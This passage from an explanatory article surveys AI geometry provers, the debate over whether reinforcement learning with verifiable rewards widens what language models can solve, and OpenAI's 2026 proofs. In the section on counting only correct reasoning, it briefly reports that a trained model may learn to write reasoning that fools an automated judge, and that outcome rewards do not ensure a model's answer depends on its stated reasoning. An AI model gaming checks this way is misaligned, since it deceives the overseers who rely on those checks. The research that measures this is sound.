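Duan and colleagues also built a harder test of 409 olympiad problems, which users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty. The numbers in the last three column headings are attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points (2,048) | Heuristics (2,048) | Heuristics (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
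| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

Random points beat AlphaGeometry only on the easier problems; at difficulty 4 and above, both solved 15. The heuristics were clearly better than random points, which solved only 218 problems even with four times as many attempts.

The methods' budgets were only partly equal. Every method ran on the same 64-core machine and had 90 minutes to run its engine. AlphaGeometry also had a graphics processor and a separate 90 minutes to generate points. But to fit these limits, Duan and colleagues reduced its search width from 512 sequences to 16 and its search depth from 16 constructions to 8.

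The engines also differ. On the IMO problems, AlphaGeometry's engine took 43 seconds on average and HAGeo's took 1.75. Each run was limited to 60 seconds, so AlphaGeometry's engine probably ran out of time more often. HAGeo's engine can also work with two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't. To prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on a circle, it can define X′ as the intersection of the first line with the circle, prove that X′ lies on the second line, and conclude that X′ = X.

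The experiment therefore shows that a full system without a neural network can beat AlphaGeometry. Random points and AlphaGeometry's learned ones were never tested with the same engine, so whether random points are as good remains unknown.

### AlphaGeometry2 and its rivals

By then the original team had replaced AlphaGeometry with AlphaGeometry2. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system has a larger language model, 300 million training theorems and an engine more than 300 times as fast. It runs several models and search strategies in parallel and shares proved facts among them.

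AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 of the original problems. On a set of 50 covering every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, it solved 42, compared with 27 for its predecessor and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Its engine alone solved 16 of the 50. The full system also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used.

Some of AlphaGeometry2's proofs need many added points. Its proof for a problem nominated in 2009 adds more than a dozen, mostly centres of circles, and random search would be very unlikely to find such a combination. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions to this problem by calculation. A single surprising point is weaker evidence of learning. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2024 IMO geometry problem in 30 seconds by adding one unusual point, but HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds.

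Even the trained models depend heavily on search. Of the 26 problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved only by adding points, its models solved two with their single most probable answer and nine with 32 random samples. The rest required the full search.

Another result makes the contribution of training harder to judge. AlphaGeometry2 solved 27 of the 50 problems, 11 more than its engine alone, with a single language model trained for only 250 steps. The model may have learned useful constructions very quickly, or it may have learned little more than how to write valid ones, with almost any varied set of valid points being enough for a fast engine to solve those 11 problems. A run with random points could have distinguished these explanations.

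TongGeometry, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, also solved all 30 IMO problems. It used 32 processor cores and one graphics card, and took at most 38 minutes per problem. One of its language models proposes points and another estimates how many steps remain. It solved 183 of a wider set of 225 olympiad problems, while its engine alone solved 101 and AlphaGeometry 102. That set favours TongGeometry somewhat, because statistics from the same pool of problems guided how it generated its training data, although the data included none of the test problems.

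Some failures come from missing points and others from missing rules. *Newclid* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry's language model failed on a 2019 problem, but the engine completed the proof when people supplied three points by hand. Two problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve usually call for techniques such as inversion, which its engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues think the engine could solve these problems without such techniques, but only with longer proofs and more added points.

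InternGeometry solved both of those problems. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, gave it an engine with a larger library of theorems. Its language model proposes intermediate statements as well as points, reads the engine's response and tries again, for up to 200 steps. During training, it receives a reward for adding a point only if the completed proof uses that point. After training on about 13,000 examples, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, with up to 256 attempts at each.

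### Geometry proving in 2026

For a time, geometry needed its own systems. At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry problem because the general proof language Lean lacked many of the necessary definitions, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains. At the 2025 IMO, ByteDance still used a separate geometry program, which *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes as a major redesign of TongGeometry. But at the same competition, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language and solved the geometry problem without a geometry engine.

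*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) produced Lean-checked proofs for 44 IMO geometry problems, including one from 2026. A language model plans the proof, including any extra points, and turns suitable steps into polynomials. An algebra program then looks for multipliers, like −y/2 in the isosceles example, that express the goal in terms of the assumptions, and Lean checks the result.

For 14 of the 44 problems, the automatic translation into Lean produced a false statement. MechGeo disproved these statements by constructing counterexamples, then proved the versions that experts had corrected. A translation error can therefore keep a prover from solving a problem it could otherwise solve.

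### Crediting the model for the new points

Adding useful points lets the engine prove theorems it could not prove alone, even if the points are chosen at random. A program that tries every possible construction in turn would eventually reach the same points as a trained model, so the model only changes the order in which they are tried. To credit learning, a study has to compare the trained model with a simple untrained generator on the same engine.

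The table compares sources of points on the 30 IMO problems. It includes results from *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which gave prompted general models and a small trained model the same engine and time limit.

| Source of points | Engine alone | With points | Computing per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine: heuristics | 14 | 18 | 250 workers, 1.5 hours |
| AlphaGeometry's engine: trained model | 14 | 25 | About 250 cores and 4 GPUs, 1.5 hours |
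| HAGeo's engine: random | 15 | 25 | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
| HAGeo's engine: heuristics | 15 | 28 | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
| Euclid-Omni's engine: GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 17 | 1.5 hours |
| Euclid-Omni's engine: trained model | 16 | 22 | 1.5 hours |
| TongGeometry's engine: trained models | 18 | 30 | 32 cores and 1 GPU, up to 38 minutes |
| AlphaGeometry2's engine: trained models | 15 | 30 | Several models on Google's TPU chips |

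Two of these engines allow a direct comparison between a trained model and the alternatives. The trained model solved seven more problems than the heuristics on AlphaGeometry's engine and five more than the prompted models on Euclid-Omni's. Li and colleagues trained their model on only 100,000 examples, so learning to propose useful points doesn't require vast amounts of data. Training evidently helped in both cases, but neither study tested the kind of generator that worked so well in HAGeo.

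None of the studies in the table ran a trained model and random points on the same engine. The 30 IMO problems are no longer a good test for this comparison, because HAGeo's heuristics already solve 28 of them. A better test would use problems that require several new points together, since a generator that uses little compute is least likely to find such combinations by chance.

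## Does training add reasoning ability or make search cheaper?

In the geometry provers, a language model proposes points and a separate engine finds the proof. Language models can also write whole solutions, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now train them to do this better using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code on tests, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early models trained this way.

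Trained models solve far more problems on the first try than the base models they started from. They may have learned new ways to reason, or the base models may already have been able to write the same solutions but rarely did, in which case training only reduces the number of attempts needed.

### Pass@k

To tell these explanations apart, researchers give the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample independently succeeds with probability p, then

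pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem with each sample, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. If the chance is one in a million, pass@256 is only about 0.03%, and reaching 92% would take around 2.6 million samples. The model can in principle solve both problems, because both chances are above zero.

Since p is unknown in practice, researchers draw n samples, with n at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain a correct one:

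pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 120 groups of three. Of these, 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

This average can favour one model at small k and another at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 96%.

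### Evidence that training makes sampling more efficient

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models when they compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition.

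The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that RLAF uses for SAT solvers. The table shows pass@k in percent.

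| Model | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was much better than the base model when each had one attempt, and about level with it when each had 256. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. These figures are therefore stronger evidence that training didn't widen the range of solvable problems than that it narrowed the range.

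The narrowing is clearer after 450 steps, but it may be partly due to the small training set. With 128 problems per step, the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. The last 300 steps added 16 points at k = 1 on those problems but only 3 on new ones.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model missed. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this check covered only two problems.

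Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes sampling more efficient but keeps the model within the limits of its base model. In their NeurIPS slides, they add that this also holds for Magistral Medium, a 2025 model they describe as near the frontier.

### Counting only correct reasoning

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as solutions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. A language model doesn't guess uniformly, but with many attempts it too can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

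Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain of thought several times.

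They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no gain on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems all had whole-number answers and didn't cover physics.

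Yue and colleagues had already checked by hand the models' reasoning on AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. They found correct reasoning for five of six problems in the base model's answers and four of six in the trained model's. The base model showed no sign of relying more on guessing, but the check covered very few problems and a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested.

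The stricter measure's weak point is its judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. Their programming results avoid the problem, because a program that passes all its tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. On most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than the model it was trained from, even with up to 1,024 attempts. That starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the result may not apply to ordinary base models.

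Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model produces correct and faulty reasoning equally often, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55. Correct reasoning receives a higher reward than this on average and faulty reasoning a lower one, so training makes correct reasoning more common. The argument applies only when each group of samples contains both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover problems on which every sample fails.

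The improvement is also incomplete. On training problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, typically only about 70% of its correct answers came with correct reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from its tests that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning or that another model can recover the answer from that reasoning.

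### Training on problems the base model fails

RLVR has difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves. GRPO compares each sample's reward with the average of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every sample fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight samples per group, a problem the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in about one group in 13. At a success rate of one in a million, this falls to about one group in 125,000.

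But training on other problems can raise that chance. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time, so it gets the whole solution right about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it gets the whole solution right about 11% of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though training only made correct steps more likely.

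*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar effect in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training set all puzzles with solutions of the form A/B + C or longer versions of it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when given many more attempts. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, the model used the missing form correctly, first with three numbers and later within four-number solutions.

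*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest change. It adapts Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by coloured tapes, into programming problems with a syntax that no model could have seen before. On one family of problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress.

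Sun and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first rewarded it for the share of test cases passed, which produced a few complete solutions, and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole test set.

The base model's chance of success may not have been exactly zero. It failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, which suggests an average chance below about one in 4,000. Qu notes in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that no finite number of samples can distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Still, a user limited to 128 attempts per problem would have solved none of the problems before training and all of them after.

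The result concerns a narrow family of artificial problems. In a second task, simulating a bouncing ball, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar difficulties, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising that certain starting conditions make the motion repeat.

The evidence on longer training is less clear. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 method, used prolonged reinforcement learning to solve puzzles on which the base model did poorly. Wen and colleagues report that its developers also saw a loss of capacity, as measured by pass@k.

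Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems the model could barely solve or just failed to, and trained it on solutions written by a teacher. Reinforcement learning followed. The teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve.

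Qu argues that these studies disagree because their models started with different abilities. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, training mainly makes it more reliable. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, training let a small Qwen model solve 29 GSM8K problems it had previously missed, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. If a model has the individual skills but can't combine them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first.

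In Qu's experiments with three small models, some performed every individual step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest number of worked examples made reinforcement learning effective. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning can build new combinations if the model learns the separate skills first. In its hardest test, models prepared this way scored 30% to 60%, compared with 15% to 44% for models that had first trained on complete combinations.

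### Comparing language models with exact solvers

Yue and colleagues draw a model's attempts as paths through a search tree, with training making the rewarded paths more likely. They compare this search with the game of Go, where AlphaGo discovered a famous move that no human had taught it, and don't mention branch-and-bound. In their slides, they put the number of possible actions at around 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for language models. They argue that in such a large space, a language model must stay close to what its base model tends to produce to earn any reward, so it rarely discovers anything else.

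The tree picture also applies to learned branching. Strong branching makes good choices but takes a lot of computation, and the 2019 graph network reproduced part of the benefit in much less time. Similarly, a base model solves many problems when given 256 attempts, which also takes a lot of computation, and a trained model solves some of them in one attempt.

An exact solver would reach the answer anyway, so a trained branching rule affects only how much computation the search takes. A trained language model, however, can lose solutions, as it did on four AIME problems, and in this respect it is more like He and colleagues' model for discarding nodes.

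Independent sampling also doesn't eliminate possibilities as it goes, which is how an exact search finishes. A branch-and-bound solver never reopens a node it has closed, and a CDCL solver records a new clause after each conflict. A failed sample rules nothing out, so the next sample may repeat the same mistake, and even a thousand failures don't prove that a problem has no solution.

With enough samples, a model will eventually produce any text to which it gives a positive probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even choosing tokens at random would work with an astronomically large number of samples. Their experiments, however, used a common setting, top-p = 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. The model could never write a solution that needed an excluded token, however many samples it drew. Whether a base model can already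 reach a solution therefore depends partly on how researchers sample from it.

A language model also isn't limited to a fixed list of steps. No branching order helps on Jeroslow's problem, but a model can write the short argument about odd and even numbers. It can state a lemma, prove it once and reuse it, or define a new object, as the geometry provers do when they add points.

Even with an exact solver, needing less computation can determine whether someone gets an answer. For example, the sixty-triangle problem in the first section is practical to solve only with the good branching order.

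### Testing the argument on proofs from late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, one of three results in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The 1991 conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions the year before. The proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day.

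In principle, a much simpler program could also find this proof of local smoothing. Lean checks each step against fixed rules, so the program could write out every possible text in order of length and test each one. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 characters, so the program would never find the proof in practice.

OpenAI's models only reached one of these texts sooner, but the same is true of every human mathematician who has found a proof that Lean can express. If being reachable in principle meant that no new ability was involved, no mathematician would ever have shown any. A useful test therefore has to measure what a person or program can do with limited time and computation.

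By that test, the late-2026 systems have considerable ability. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if failures used as much computation as successes, the total per result was about eleven times as high. That is still very little search compared with listing all possible proofs.

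Some results took far more computation. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to prove in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Because success depends on the size of the computing budget, comparisons between systems should include it.

In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), observed that language models' most notable results had tended to be examples or counterexamples. Such results are easier to explain as efficient search, because a single object can settle the question, much as one added point can complete a geometry proof. But by Leech and colleagues' count, only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, and local smoothing also required a general argument. In December OpenAI's models produced another major counterexample,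 which disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

Some of the October proofs build on one another. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a rational solution. Leech and colleagues note that this 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release. A branching rule can't do anything comparable, because it never adds a theorem that later searches can use.

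These proofs don't show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI published compute estimates, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but no comparison with the base model given the same budget. A better base model or a longer search could account for part of the success. Yue and colleagues' conclusion about the models they tested could therefore be correct even though later systems prove major theorems.

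In another of OpenAI's October results, its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time to solve SAT formulas with at most three literals per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lean checked the proof. Some formulas still have only exponentially long resolution proofs, so a subexponential algorithm must use steps that ordinary CDCL solvers lack. DoNews reports that much research remains before the result leads to practical algorithms.
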